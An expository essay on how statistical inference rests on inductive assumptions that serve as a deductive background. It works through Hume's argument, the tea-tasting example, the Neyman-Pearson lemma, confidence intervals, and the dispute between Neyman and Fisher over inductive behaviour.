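# Inductive assumptions as a deductive background in statistical inference: the Neyman-Pearson and Bayesian views

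## Deduction, induction and statistical models

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions from data about matters the data do not settle on their own, such as how a drug will affect patients who have not yet taken it or what unpolled voters think. Two schools have shaped the subject. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed their theory from the late 1920s, chose statistical procedures by how often those procedures would go wrong in repeated use. Bayesian statisticians, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, start from degrees of belief in rival hypotheses and revise them using the data.

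Both schools prove most of their results by deduction from a probability model that the statistician assumes. But they also draw conclusions about unobserved cases, and these conclusions cannot be deduced from observations alone. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe statistical models as tools for drawing inductive inferences "on a deductive background".

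### Three kinds of inference

A deductive inference is one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. An example is "Every cup on the tray contains milk, and this cup is on the tray, so this cup contains milk." Anyone who accepts these premises but denies the conclusion contradicts themselves.

An ampliative inference has a conclusion that goes beyond what its premises entail. In David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), a man who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. His conclusion is very reasonable, but it could be false without contradiction, since the watch might have drifted ashore in a chest.

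An inductive inference is an ampliative inference from observed cases to unobserved cases or to a general claim. All the bread I have eaten has nourished me, so the next loaf will too. (Hume thought that the watch inference rests on the same footing in the end, since it is experience that teaches us where watches come from.)

Deduction can rule out any hypothesis that contradicts the observations, but it gives no ground for preferring one of the surviving hypotheses to another. Eagle (2023) illustrates this in *Probability and Inductive Logic* with an example from geology. Ripple marks in a rock face far from any sea are consistent with slow processes of the kind still at work today, and also with an ancient upheaval that has no present counterpart. Geologists preferred the slow processes, a conclusion that the ripple marks do not entail.

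### Hume's argument

Hume asked what entitles anyone to take that further step. His answer, in a compressed form, runs as follows.

1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases takes for granted that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones.
2. Support for this resemblance would have to come either from demonstration, meaning reasoning of the kind found in geometry, or from experience.
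3. Demonstration cannot supply it, because demonstration establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in nature's changing its course.
4. Experience cannot supply it without circularity, because every argument from experience already takes the resemblance for granted.
5. Therefore no non-circular argument supports the resemblance, or any inductive inference that depends on it.

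Hume bases premise 3 on what we can clearly conceive. Something might fall from the clouds, look exactly like snow, and taste of salt or burn like fire. This would astonish us, but the description is coherent. Premise 4 answers the reply most people give first, that induction has served us well so far. It has, but concluding that it will continue to do so means reasoning from past cases to future ones, which is the practice that needs support.

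Hume considers and rejects a subtler reply in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Applied to bread, the reply is that past loaves nourished us, so they must have had some power to nourish, and whatever has that power will nourish us again. Hume answers that past experience shows at most that those loaves had the power at that time, and the next loaf merely looks like them. To add that things which look alike have like powers is to assume again that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is the assumption that needed justifying.

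Scholars dispute how much Hume thought he had shown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports that Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that the mind does not form its expectations by reasoning, and not as denying that those expectations have any justification. Most readers have nevertheless taken his argument as sceptical, and statisticians have to face the sceptical version.

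"Demonstrative" in premise 3 does not mean "deductive". A deductive argument can have matters of fact as premises, and then its conclusion may be a matter of fact too. So premise 3 does not rule out a deductive argument about the next loaf, as long as one of the argument's premises comes from somewhere other than pure reasoning. Hume would object to such an argument under premise 4, by asking how anyone came to know the factual premise.

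### Adding a premise

Consider the following inference:

Every raven observed so far is black.
Therefore, all ravens are black.

This is inductive, and the conclusion may be false although the premise is true. Now add a premise:

Every raven observed so far is black.
All ravens share one colour.
Therefore, all ravens are black.

With the added premise that all ravens share one colour, the argument is deductive, provided that somebody has observed at least one raven. A single black raven would do as well as a thousand, because the premise supplies the rest of the support. But once we have seen one black raven, the claim that all ravens share one colour is true in exactly the same circumstances as the claim that all ravens are black. A white raven would falsify both. Anyone who doubted the original conclusion therefore has just as much reason to doubt the added premise, so making the argument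 deductive has not reduced the doubt.

Magnus (2008), in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference*, observes that we can make any ampliative argument deductive by adding the conditional "if these premises are true, then so is this conclusion". Conversely, if a deductive argument has an uncertain premise, we can replace that premise with the evidence for it and call the whole argument ampliative. Magnus concludes that the two versions justify the conclusion equally well, and that the inductive risk "cannot be shirked", whether it lies in a premise or in a rule of inference.

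This seems right about justification, but the rewriting is still useful because a written premise is easier to examine than a habit of inference. People can ask whether other species of bird come in one colour, and they can find out that their disagreement about ravens comes from a disagreement about birds in general.

An inductive assumption is a premise that links observed to unobserved cases. Statisticians rarely assume anything as strong as that all ravens are the same colour. They typically assume that the same probabilities govern the cases they have seen and the cases they have not. Otsuka (2021), in *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?*, treats this as a mathematical form of Hume's uniformity of nature, in which individual outcomes may vary but the probability model behind them stays the same from one observation to the next. Otsuka adds that modern statistics lets people state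 their inductive inferences exactly and work out how accurate those inferences are if the assumptions hold, but that it does not answer Hume's scepticism.

### Five cups of tea

The assumptions are visible in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) adapts from one the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1935. A student says she can taste whether milk or tea went into the cup first. An experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a fair coin before each to decide the order of pouring, and the student names the order correctly for all five.

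The sample space is the set of all data sets that the study could have produced. Each of the five answers is either right or wrong, so the sample space contains 2⁵ = 32 sequences, including the actual data.

The guessing hypothesis is that the student has a chance of 1/2 of being right on each cup. The skill hypothesis is that her chance is 3/4, which would make her a good but fallible taster. Each hypothesis gives a probability to each of the 32 sequences, and so defines a probability distribution over the sample space. A statistical model is a set of such distributions, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ, and the statistician assumes that the true distribution is among them. Here θ is the student's chance of a right answer, and the model allows it two values, 1/2 and 3/4. A larger model would allow every value from 0 to 1.

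Under either hypothesis, a particular sequence with k right answers and 5 − k wrong ones has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)⁵⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the number of such sequences gives the probability of exactly k right answers.

| Cups right | Sequences | Probability if θ = 1/2 | Probability if θ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1/32 (3.1%) | 243/1024 (23.7%) |
| 4 | 5 | 5/32 (15.6%) | 405/1024 (39.6%) |
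| 3 | 10 | 10/32 (31.3%) | 270/1024 (26.4%) |
| 2 | 10 | 10/32 (31.3%) | 90/1024 (8.8%) |
| 1 | 5 | 5/32 (15.6%) | 15/1024 (1.5%) |
| 0 | 1 | 1/32 (3.1%) | 1/1024 (0.1%) |

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. For the student's five right answers, the guessing hypothesis has a likelihood of 1/32 and the skill hypothesis one of 243/1024. Each probability column in the table adds up to one because it covers every possible outcome under a single hypothesis. The two likelihoods, in the top row, add up to about 0.27. They need not add up to one because they are not probabilities of the hypotheses. For the same reason, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood need not be the most believable. In the more general model, that hypothesis is θ = 1, that she never makes a mistake, and few people would believe it on the evidence of five cups.

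Hume could not see what reasoning would draw a conclusion from a hundred similar instances that it would not draw from one. Given the model, simple arithmetic does this. Each right answer is one and a half times as probable under skill as under guessing, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to 1 after one right answer and about 7.6 to 1 after five. But this does not help someone who has not already accepted the model.

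### What the set-up assumes

Writing the example down in this way took several assumptions, some of them easy to miss.

The model assumes that the trials are independent, so that whether she is right about one cup does not affect her chance on the next, and that her chance is the same for every cup. Independence lets us multiply the five separate chances. If she is guessing, tossing a coin to settle the order in each cup does much to justify both assumptions. Even if she says "milk first" every time, she has a chance of 1/2 on each cup, independently of the others, as long as the coin is fair and neither the colour of the tea nor the experimenter's face reveals the order. If she has some skill, the coin tosses justify much less. Her palate may tire by the fourth cup, or she may learn as she goes, and then no single number describes her ability.

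The assumption of a constant chance also connects the five cups she tasted to any she has yet to taste. Under a rival hypothesis, her chance is 3/4 for the first five cups and 1/2 for every cup after that. Both this and the skill hypothesis give the observed data a probability of 243/1024, and no result from those five cups could distinguish them. The model rules out the rival by assuming that the chance does not change, and so settles a small instance of Hume's problem of induction by stipulation.

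The experimenter fixed the number of cups at five in advance. If the experimenter had planned to stop at the first wrong answer, with a maximum of five cups, the sample space would have had six members instead of 32, but the record of the student's five right answers would have been the same. The two schools disagree about whether such a plan should affect the conclusion.

The final assumption is that one of the model's hypotheses is true. The model has only two, and neither is true of a student whose real chance is 0.6.

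### Chance and credence

So far, "probability" has meant only chance, a feature of the world such as the proportion of cups she would get right in a long run of tastings. Under the skill hypothesis, her chance of a right answer is 3/4. Probability can also mean credence, or degree of belief. On one well-known account, having a credence of 3/4 in a claim means being willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true.

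Neyman and Pearson's theory uses only chances. A run of five right answers can have a chance because it can happen repeatedly, with a certain frequency. The hypothesis "she is guessing" is either true or false once and for all, so it has no such frequency. Neyman and Pearson therefore gave probabilities to the possible data under each hypothesis, but not to the hypotheses themselves.

Bayesians also put credences on the hypotheses. An experimenter who thinks, before any tea has been drunk, that a special palate is rather unlikely might have a credence of 1/3 in skill and 2/3 in guessing. Each hypothesis specifies the chances of the various data, and the credences measure how strongly the experimenter believes each hypothesis. The notation reflects this difference between the schools, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on statistics explains. Classical statisticians write the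 probability of data s under hypothesis h as Pₕ(s), where h only labels the distribution. Bayesians write P(s | h), the probability of s given h, because they treat h as something that can itself have a probability. The match between schools and interpretations is not perfect, and some Bayesians would rather do without chances altogether.

In either notation, the model's consequences are deduced. If the student is guessing and the assumptions hold, it follows that the chance of five right answers in a row is 1 in 32. But the experimenter wanted to know whether the student is guessing. The question for both schools is what else they can deduce once the model is assumed, and whether any of it answers the experimenter's question.

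## Neyman-Pearson tests and confidence intervals as deductions from a model

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence for or against a single hypothesis. They looked instead for rules for accepting and rejecting hypotheses that would not mislead people too often in the long run. The statistician E. L. Lehmann, in his biographical memoir *Jerzy Neyman*, describes the resulting theory as deriving the best procedures as "solutions to clearly stated mathematical problems".

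### A test and its errors

A test is a rule that divides the sample space in two. If the data fall in one part, the rejection region, the experimenter rejects the hypothesis under test. If they fall in the other part, the experimenter accepts it or, more cautiously, remains in doubt. One test of the guessing hypothesis (θ = 1/2) is to reject it only if the student gets all five cups right. Its rejection region contains one of the 32 possible sequences.

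A test can lead to an error of the first kind, which is rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, or an error of the second kind, which is accepting it when it is false. The significance level of a test is the probability of an error of the first kind if the hypothesis is true. For the five-cup test this is 1/32, or 3.1%. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when some particular alternative is true. Against the skill hypothesis (θ = 3/4), the five-cup test has a power of 243/1024, or about 24%, so a student with that much skill would fail it about three times in four.

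Power depends on which alternative is true. A student whose chance is θ passes the five-cup test with probability θ⁵, which is 8% when θ is 0.6 and 59% when θ is 0.9.

The experimenter could raise the power by rejecting the guessing hypothesis on four right answers as well as five. The power against a θ of 3/4 would then rise to 63%, but the significance level would rise to 6/32, or almost 19%. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Requiring more votes protects the innocent but lets more of the guilty go free. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, they wrote, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

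Even the choice of which hypothesis to test can depend on whose interests are at stake. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, gave the example of a food additive that may cause cancer. He called the error that is more important to avoid the "error of the first kind". The manufacturer may most want to avoid wrongly calling the additive carcinogenic, and would then test the hypothesis that it is harmless. Consumers would rather test the hypothesis that it is carcinogenic, and reject that hypothesis only on strong evidence.

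### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

If the experimenter will not accept a significance level above 5%, the rejection region for five cups can contain only one sequence of answers, because two would have a total probability of 6.25% under guessing. Every sequence has the same probability under guessing, so 32 different tests have a level of 1/32. One of them rejects the guessing hypothesis only if the answers come out right, wrong, right, right, wrong. This test has the same probability of an error of the first kind as the sensible test, which rejects only if all five answers are right.

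The tests differ in power. Under the skill hypothesis, a sequence with k right answers has probability 3ᵏ/1024. The test that rejects on five right answers therefore has power 243/1024, the strange test has power 27/1024, and a test that rejects on five wrong answers has power 1/1024. The experimenter needs an alternative hypothesis to choose among the tests. Neyman recalled that he and Fisher had disagreed about this in the 1930s, and held that the problem of finding the best test has no definite solution without a specified alternative.

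The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives a general way to find the best test of a hypothesis H₀ against an alternative H₁ when each gives a definite probability to every possible data set. Call the probabilities of data set x under the two hypotheses p₀(x) and p₁(x). Suppose a rejection region R contains every data set whose likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is greater than some number c, and none whose ratio is less than c. Then no test with a significance level as low as that of R has more power than R against H₁.

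To prove this, let S be the rejection region of any rival test with P₀(S) ≤ P₀(R). Data sets in both regions add the same amount to the power of each test, so we can remove them and let R′ and S′ be what remains of R and S.

1. Because P₀(S) ≤ P₀(R), it is also true that P₀(S′) ≤ P₀(R′).
2. Every data set in R′ has p₁ ≥ c·p₀, so P₁(R′) ≥ c·P₀(R′).
3. Every data set in S′ lies outside R and has p₁ ≤ c·p₀, so P₁(S′) ≤ c·P₀(S′).
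4. Therefore P₁(S′) ≤ c·P₀(S′) ≤ c·P₀(R′) ≤ P₁(R′). Adding back the shared data sets gives P₁(S) ≤ P₁(R).

The significance level limits the total probability, under the null hypothesis, of the data sets in the rejection region. Adding a data set to the region uses up p₀ of that limit, where p₀ is its probability under the null hypothesis, and increases the test's power by p₁, its probability under the alternative. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the experimenter gets the most powerful test by adding the data sets with the highest ratio p₁/p₀ first.

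In the tea example the likelihood ratio of skill to guessing is 3ᵏ/2⁵, which rises with the number of right answers. The best tests therefore reject guessing when the student gets at least some minimum number right. The same tests are best against every alternative above 1/2, so the experimenter can pick the best test without knowing how skilled the student might be. But a student who can taste the difference and has the two tastes the wrong way round has a θ below 1/2, and the best test for detecting her ability rejects guessing when she gets too many wrong. No single test is best against both kinds of student, and Neyman and Pearson found the same when they tested the mean of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution against alternatives on both sides.

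Choosing a worse test can noticeably raise the chance of missing a real difference. One of Neyman and Pearson's examples concerns the spread of a normal population whose mean is known. The best test uses the squared distances of the observations from that mean, while a test many people would use takes squared distances from the sample average. With five observations, a significance level of 1% and a true standard deviation twice the hypothesised one, the best test fails to detect the difference 42% of the time and the other test 49%.

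### More cups

The lemma gives the best test for a given experiment, but with five cups even the best test is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an experiment with fifteen cups, in which the experimenter rejects the hypothesis of guessing on twelve or more right answers. Of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences, 455 have twelve right answers, 105 have thirteen, 15 have fourteen and 1 has fifteen. These 576 sequences give a significance level of 1.76%. Adding the 1,365 sequences with eleven right answers would raise the level to 5.9%, so twelve is the lowest threshold that keeps it under 5%.

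Multiplying each count by 3ᵏ/4¹⁵ and adding the results gives a power of about 46% against θ = 3/4. The table lists this figure with those for other tests and other values of θ.

| Cups | Reject guessing on | Level (θ = 1/2) | Power if θ = 0.6 | Power if θ = 3/4 | Power if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 right | 3.1% | 7.8% | 23.7% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 4 or more | 18.8% | 33.7% | 63.3% | 91.9% |
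| 15 | 12 or more | 1.8% | 9.1% | 46.1% | 94.4% |
| 23 | 16 or more | 4.7% | 23.7% | 80.4% | 99.9% |

Fifteen cups give a lower significance level than five and almost twice the power against a θ of 3/4. Raising that power to 80% at a level below 5% takes 23 cups, and even then a student with a θ of 0.6 would usually fail. Researchers can calculate all of these figures before the experiment, and Neyman wanted them to do so. He complained that many textbooks neglected power, and said that an experiment with a level of 1% and a power of 2% against an important alternative was not worth performing.

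### A confidence interval for a mean

A test is used to decide whether to reject a particular value of the parameter, while a confidence interval gives a range of values. The procedure for constructing the interval is defined by its coverage, the probability that the interval it produces contains the true value.

Neyman's example was a clinic that measures each patient's blood sugar several times because every analysis is subject to error. Suppose that the clinic makes n = 4 analyses per patient, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and known standard deviation σ = 6 milligrams per decilitre. Let μ be a patient's true level and X̄ the average of the patient's readings. A 95% confidence interval for μ follows in five steps.

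1. Each reading is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because the readings are independent, their variances add, so the average X̄ is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. Here that is 6/√4 = 3.
2. Subtract μ from X̄ and divide by σ/√n, and call the result Z. Then Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the value of μ.
3. A variable with that distribution lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 95%.
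4. Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 exactly when μ lies between X̄ − 1.96σ/√n and X̄ + 1.96σ/√n. These are two descriptions of the same event.
5. So the interval X̄ ± 1.96σ/√n contains μ with probability 95%.

In the clinic the interval is the average reading plus or minus 5.9. For a patient whose readings average 104, it runs from 98.1 to 109.9.

Coverage holds for every value of μ because of step 2. Z has the same distribution whether a patient's true level is 70 or 300, so the clinic can know how often its procedure succeeds without knowing μ. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, required that the interval contain the true value with the chosen probability, whatever that value is and whatever the values of any other unknown parameters. The 95% is a property of the procedure, and Neyman denied that it was the probability that this patient's level lies between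 98.1 and 109.9.

The same paper gives a general way to construct such intervals from tests. The method assigns each possible value of the parameter an acceptance region, a set of data that has a probability of 95% if that value is the true one. The interval consists of all the values whose acceptance regions contain the observed data. It therefore contains the true value exactly when the data fall in the true value's acceptance region, which has a probability of 95% by construction.

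The method can also give a lower limit on the student's ability. Suppose that the experimenter rejects every value of θ that gives a probability of 5% or less to a result as good as hers or better. After five right answers out of five, the remaining values are those with θ⁵ > 0.05, so the interval runs from about 0.55 to 1. It excludes 1/2, in agreement with the test. If she is in fact guessing, the interval excludes the true value only when she gets all five right, so the coverage is 31/32, or 96.9%. If her θ is above 0.55, the interval always contains it, and the coverage is 100%. The coverage varies because there are only six possible scores. Neyman noted that in such cases one can require a coverage of at least 95% at every parameter value instead of exactly 95%.

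Two intervals can have the same coverage and very different widths. Neyman imagined ten independent observations drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown limit θ. One 90% interval runs from about 1.54 to 2.86 times their average. Another runs from the largest observation to 1.26 times that value. In a hundred simulated experiments, each interval contained the true limit about 90% of the time, but the first is on average about 0.65θ wide and the second about 0.24θ. We can compare intervals with the same coverage by their width, as we compare tests with the same significance level by their power.

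### The premises

Every figure so far comes from a calculation that requires assumptions about how the data arise. The table shows where each assumption enters.

| Assumption | In the tea test | In the clinic's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the distribution | Each answer is right or wrong, with chance θ of being right | Each reading is normal around μ |
| Constancy | θ is the same for every cup | μ and σ are the same for every reading |
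| Independence | The chances of the separate answers multiply | The variances of the readings add |
| Known quantities | A guesser's chance is exactly 1/2 | σ is 6 |
| Sampling plan | The experimenter pours a fixed number of cups | The clinic makes four analyses per patient |
| Rule chosen in advance | The rejection region does not depend on the answers | The formula does not depend on the readings |

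The first three rows together state the assumption that the observations are normal, independent and identically distributed, as Spanos (2006) describes for the normal case in *Where do statistical models come from?*. The results are exact as long as these assumptions hold, but dependence between observations can make the calculations badly wrong.

Different results depend on different assumptions. The significance level of the tea test uses only the distribution under guessing, so it would still be 1/32 if no student anywhere had a θ of 3/4. The power of 24% does depend on that alternative. The claim that the test is best depends on the alternatives being above 1/2. None of these results requires the student to have the same chance on cups she has not yet tasted.

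The sampling plan matters because an error rate is a sum over the sample space. An experimenter who planned to keep pouring until the results looked impressive would have to recalculate the error rate.

The rule has to be fixed in advance for a similar reason. Suppose the experimenter sees right, wrong, right, right, wrong, and rejects guessing because this exact sequence had a probability of only 1/32 under guessing. The calculation is correct, but every other sequence of five answers has the same probability, so this practice rejects guessing whatever the student answers. Its true rate of errors of the first kind is 100%. The French mathematician Émile Borel had insisted that investigators choose their criterion before looking at the results, and Neyman credited Borel's remarks with inspiring his work with Pearson. Choosing the model from the data raises the same difficulty as choosing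 the rejection region from the data. As *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) points out, derivations of error probabilities typically treat the model as fixed and ignore any earlier use of the same data to choose it.

Randomisation is part of the plan too, and it works only if the experimenter follows the coin toss when pouring. Neyman described Whitetop, an expensive American trial of cloud seeding whose organisers said they had properly randomised the days for seeding. Rainfall was about 20% lower on seeded days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. Neyman and his colleagues then found that, in three areas 90 to 180 miles from the target, there had been less rain on seeded days even in the ten hours before seeding began. Seeding could not have caused that, and chance could hardly explain it, so Neyman concluded that something had gone wrong with the randomisation.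 He wondered whether the crews had called off flights when the morning weather reports were stormy. The original test of the seeding effect assumed that the random schedule decided which days were seeded. If the crews were deciding too, the test's significance level no longer applied to the experiment.

Predicting frequencies from probabilities requires a further assumption. The clinic expects about 95% of its intervals to be right over a year because, in a long series of independent trials with the same chance of success, the proportion of successes settles near that chance. Neyman (1937) called this an empirical law and said that applications of the theory depend on it. The problems in the series can all be different. A statistician who estimates the size of a harvest one day and the strength of a cable the next, always with 95% intervals, will still be right about 95% of the time if the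 model is correct in each case. With tests at different significance levels, the proportion of true hypotheses rejected will be close to the average of the levels. The common remark that error rates have meaning only for someone who tests the same hypothesis again and again irritated Neyman.

### A family of models and a true parameter point

In a later article, *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) describes the role of the assumptions in general terms. On his account, a researcher begins with a tentative model of the chance mechanism behind some class of phenomena, and the model usually leaves certain details open. In genetics, the mechanism might be Mendel's laws of heredity, and the open detail might be how strongly two genes are linked, meaning how often offspring inherit them together. The researcher therefore has a family of models, one for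 each value of the parameter θ. The set of values that θ may take is the parameter space.

A researcher can then try to fill in the gaps or to find out whether the model is adequate at all. In the first case, the researcher does not question the model. Neyman wrote that one then assumes the parameter space contains a "true parameter point", θ*, whose distribution is the actual distribution of the data, though nobody knows which point it is. In the tea example, the general mechanism is that the answers are independent and have a constant chance of being right, and the gap is the size of that chance.

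Neyman then explained that, for any rule that leads from data to actions, one can calculate how often the rule will prescribe each action under each possible value of θ. In a study of a polio vaccine, one can calculate how often a rule would recommend mass vaccination if the vaccine were dangerously toxic, and how often it would abandon a vaccine that protects 95% of children. These probabilities describe the rule's performance completely, "granting the adequacy of the basic model". Neyman held that all the reasoning in this part of research is deductive, and that the researcher's final choice of what to do is an act of will, which he called inductive behaviour.

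The argument for the clinic's interval can now be written out in full.

1. For every value of μ in the model, if the readings come from the distribution with that value, the procedure yields an interval containing that value with probability 95%.
2. The readings come from the distribution with some value μ* in the model.
3. Therefore the procedure yields an interval containing μ* with probability 95%.

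The first premise is a theorem, which the five steps above prove. The second is an inductive assumption about how the clinic's measurements behave, and mathematics cannot establish it. The conclusion follows deductively from the two together. The theorem has to cover every value in the model because the second premise does not specify the true one. A procedure with 95% coverage for levels below 120 and 60% for levels above it would not guarantee the clinic 95% coverage for a patient whose level it did not know.

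The tea test works the same way. If the student is guessing, and the model correctly describes the coin and the cups, then the experimenter's chance of wrongly rejecting the guessing hypothesis is 1/32.

Neither argument has any observations among its premises. The clinic could work out its coverage before seeing a patient, and the experimenter could work out the error rates before the student arrived. Her five right answers come in only when the experimenter applies the rule and, because of them, rejects the guessing hypothesis. The deduction establishes how often people who follow this rule will reject that hypothesis when it is true, but not that it is false in her case.

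## From error rates to a conclusion about the case at hand

The student got all five cups right in a test with a significance level of 1/32. Neyman held that we cannot reason from that error rate to the conclusion that she was not guessing. In his view, we can only decide what to do next.

### Inductive behaviour

In the 1957 article on inductive behaviour, Neyman compared the philosophy of science to anatomy. People walk without knowing which muscles they use, and scientists reach conclusions without noticing the mental processes involved. He analysed the last stage of research, after the data have come in, and identified three such processes.

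On Neyman's account, the researcher first imagines several sets of hypotheses that might account for the phenomena. This takes creativity and a good memory, but it is not reasoning in the way that proving a theorem is. The researcher then works out what each set implies and compares the results with the data. This step is reasoning, and all of it is deductive. Finally, in an act of will, the researcher decides to do something, even if it is only to adopt an attitude towards one of the hypotheses. Since Neyman found no reasoning in the process except deduction, he thought "inductive reasoning" a misnomer. He proposed "inductive behaviour" because the decision adjusts the researcher's future actions to the observations.

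His first illustration came from a textbook by Fisher, the most emphatic defender of inductive reasoning. Geneticists had crossed mice in four different ways and sorted the offspring by colour (black or brown) and pattern (plain or piebald). Fisher noted that if the only disturbance to the Mendelian ratios was that some types survive better than others, the four types should appear in the same proportions in all four series. To test this he calculated a chi-squared statistic by squaring the difference between the observed and expected counts in each of the 16 cells, dividing by the expected count, and adding up the results. The total was 21.832. The table has nine degrees of freedom, since nine of its counts fix the rest once we know the row and column totals. If the proportions are the same, the probability of a total at least this large is just below 1%. Fisher concluded that the departures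 were "not fortuitous".

This sounds like a deduction, but the premises do not entail it. If the proportions are the same in all four series, about one experiment in a hundred will still produce a total that large. An argument of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this result is impossible; the result occurred; so the hypothesis is false" is valid, but it stops being valid when "improbable" replaces "impossible". According to Neyman, Fisher was taking a calculated risk, by deciding to plan further experiments as if the mice differed in viability. (Neyman seems to have misread which hypothesis Fisher was rejecting. Differences in viability alone would have left the proportions equal, so a large total is evidence against that explanation. His point about the logic is unaffected.)

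In Fisher's next example, the ratio of black-eyed to red-eyed members varied somewhat among 33 families of a small crustacean. Chi-squared was 35.62 with 32 degrees of freedom, an unremarkable value, and Fisher concluded that effectively all the families agreed. Neyman wanted to know how often the test would give an unremarkable value if the families differed by an amount that mattered. If it usually would, the experiment was too small to justify any definite attitude.

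Neyman also described decisions in his own research as acts of will. His group had compared a model of a stationary universe with photographs of galaxies and "more or less abandoned (an act of will!)" the model because it fit poorly. They then decided, by another act of will, to try it again with different assumptions about observational error.

Neyman thought that writers on inductive reasoning all believed in some universal formula for how strongly a scientist should believe each hypothesis. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys used Bayes' formula with priors of his own devising, while Fisher used P-values and likelihoods. Neyman saw no way to settle which formula was right, and he thought that beliefs were too personal for any formula to govern. He also pointed out that belief is only one influence on action. For example, he bought insurance when he flew on holiday, even though he was firmly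 convinced that the aeroplane would not crash.

In the tea experiment, rejecting the guessing hypothesis might mean inviting the student back for a longer tasting. In the long run, the experimenter will then invite back 1/32 of the people who are only guessing.

### Fisher's objections

Fisher thought that treating a test as a rule of behaviour meant giving up on what scientists wanted from statistics. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he distinguished uncertainty from lack of rigour. We can be uncertain about an outcome and still state exactly how uncertain it is. Fisher saw no reason why inferences from samples to populations should not be rigorous in the same way. He remarked that mathematicians, trained almost entirely in deduction, tended to deny this, and that their denial implied that learning from observation "must always lack real cogency".

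Fisher agreed with Neyman about a good deal. He said that the inferences of classical probability theory, which run from a known population to its samples, are all deductive. Bayesians who reason about an unknown population add an assumption about the larger collection of populations from which it came, and Fisher observed that this makes their reasoning deductive too. For "reasoning of a genuinely inductive kind" he proposed likelihood as the measure of rational belief. By that measure, the student's five right answers would support skill over guessing by 7.6 to 1. But Fisher's method also starts from a model. In a problem of estimation, he wrote, we know the mathematical form of the population and lack only the values of its parameters.

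The audience attacked the paper fiercely. Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, recounts that Neyman was polite but argued that the good properties of Fisher's estimates followed from calculations about repeated sampling, not from any "magic property" of the likelihood function.

Twenty years later the dispute was more bitter. Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, attacked the phrases "repeated sampling from the same population", errors of the "second kind" and "inductive behavior", and blamed them on mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. He compared the behavioural view to the Soviet idea that research should serve a five-year plan. The insult rested on a reasonable distinction between industrial inspection and science. A factory that inspects batch after batch of bolts can work out what each kind of mistake costs,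 but scientists who publish a finding cannot calculate the consequences of being wrong, because they do not know what others will use it for.

Fisher also accused Neyman of an error in logic. Neyman accepted as proved that a 95% interval formula gives an interval that contains the unknown mean with probability 95%. Yet when the observations gave an interval from 92.99 to 93.01, he would not say that the mean lay between those numbers with probability 95%. Fisher thought Neyman was accepting a general statement while refusing to substitute particular values into it.

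Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, answered that the substitution is invalid. Suppose X is a normal variable with mean zero, so that the probability that X is less than 0 is 1/2. If we observe that X is 1.72, substituting gives "the probability that 1.72 is less than 0 is 1/2", which is absurd. Similarly, the probability of exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 1/2, but after two heads nobody would say that 2 equals 1 with probability 1/2. The theorem about intervals concerns random variables, but the endpoints the clinic calculated, 98.1 and 109.9, are fixed numbers.

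Neyman was right that the 95% does not carry over by deduction. But in his example we can see that 1.72 is not less than 0, while the clinic cannot see whether this patient's true level lies between 98.1 and 109.9. So his examples do not show whether it is reasonable for the clinic to be 95% confident that it does. Someone might defend this confidence with the extra principle that if all you know about a case is that it belongs to a class in which 95% are successes, you should be 95% confident that it is a success. The model does not entail this principle, which applies only if the data contain no further information about whether this case is a success.

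### Pearson's view and Neyman's practice

Pearson (1955), in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, denied that Russian ideas had influenced Neyman-Pearson theory. "The original heresy", he wrote, was his own. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, explains that the heresy was the use of alternative hypotheses, and that Pearson was not claiming the behavioural reading as his own. Pearson recalled that some of his early ideas came to him as he sat on a gate overlooking an experimental blackcurrant plot, trying to express mathematically what scientists need from a test. The resemblance to industrial inspection became apparent only after he and Neyman had worked out the theory's main lines. Pearson also said that they had always shared Fisher's view of a test as "a means of learning", and he complained in 1974 that people had concentrated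 on behavioural interpretations "to an absurd extent often".

Mayo concludes that Pearson kept the methods but rejected the philosophy that bears his name. His later statements support this well. The early evidence is more mixed, since his 1933 paper with Neyman already presents tests as rules of behaviour.

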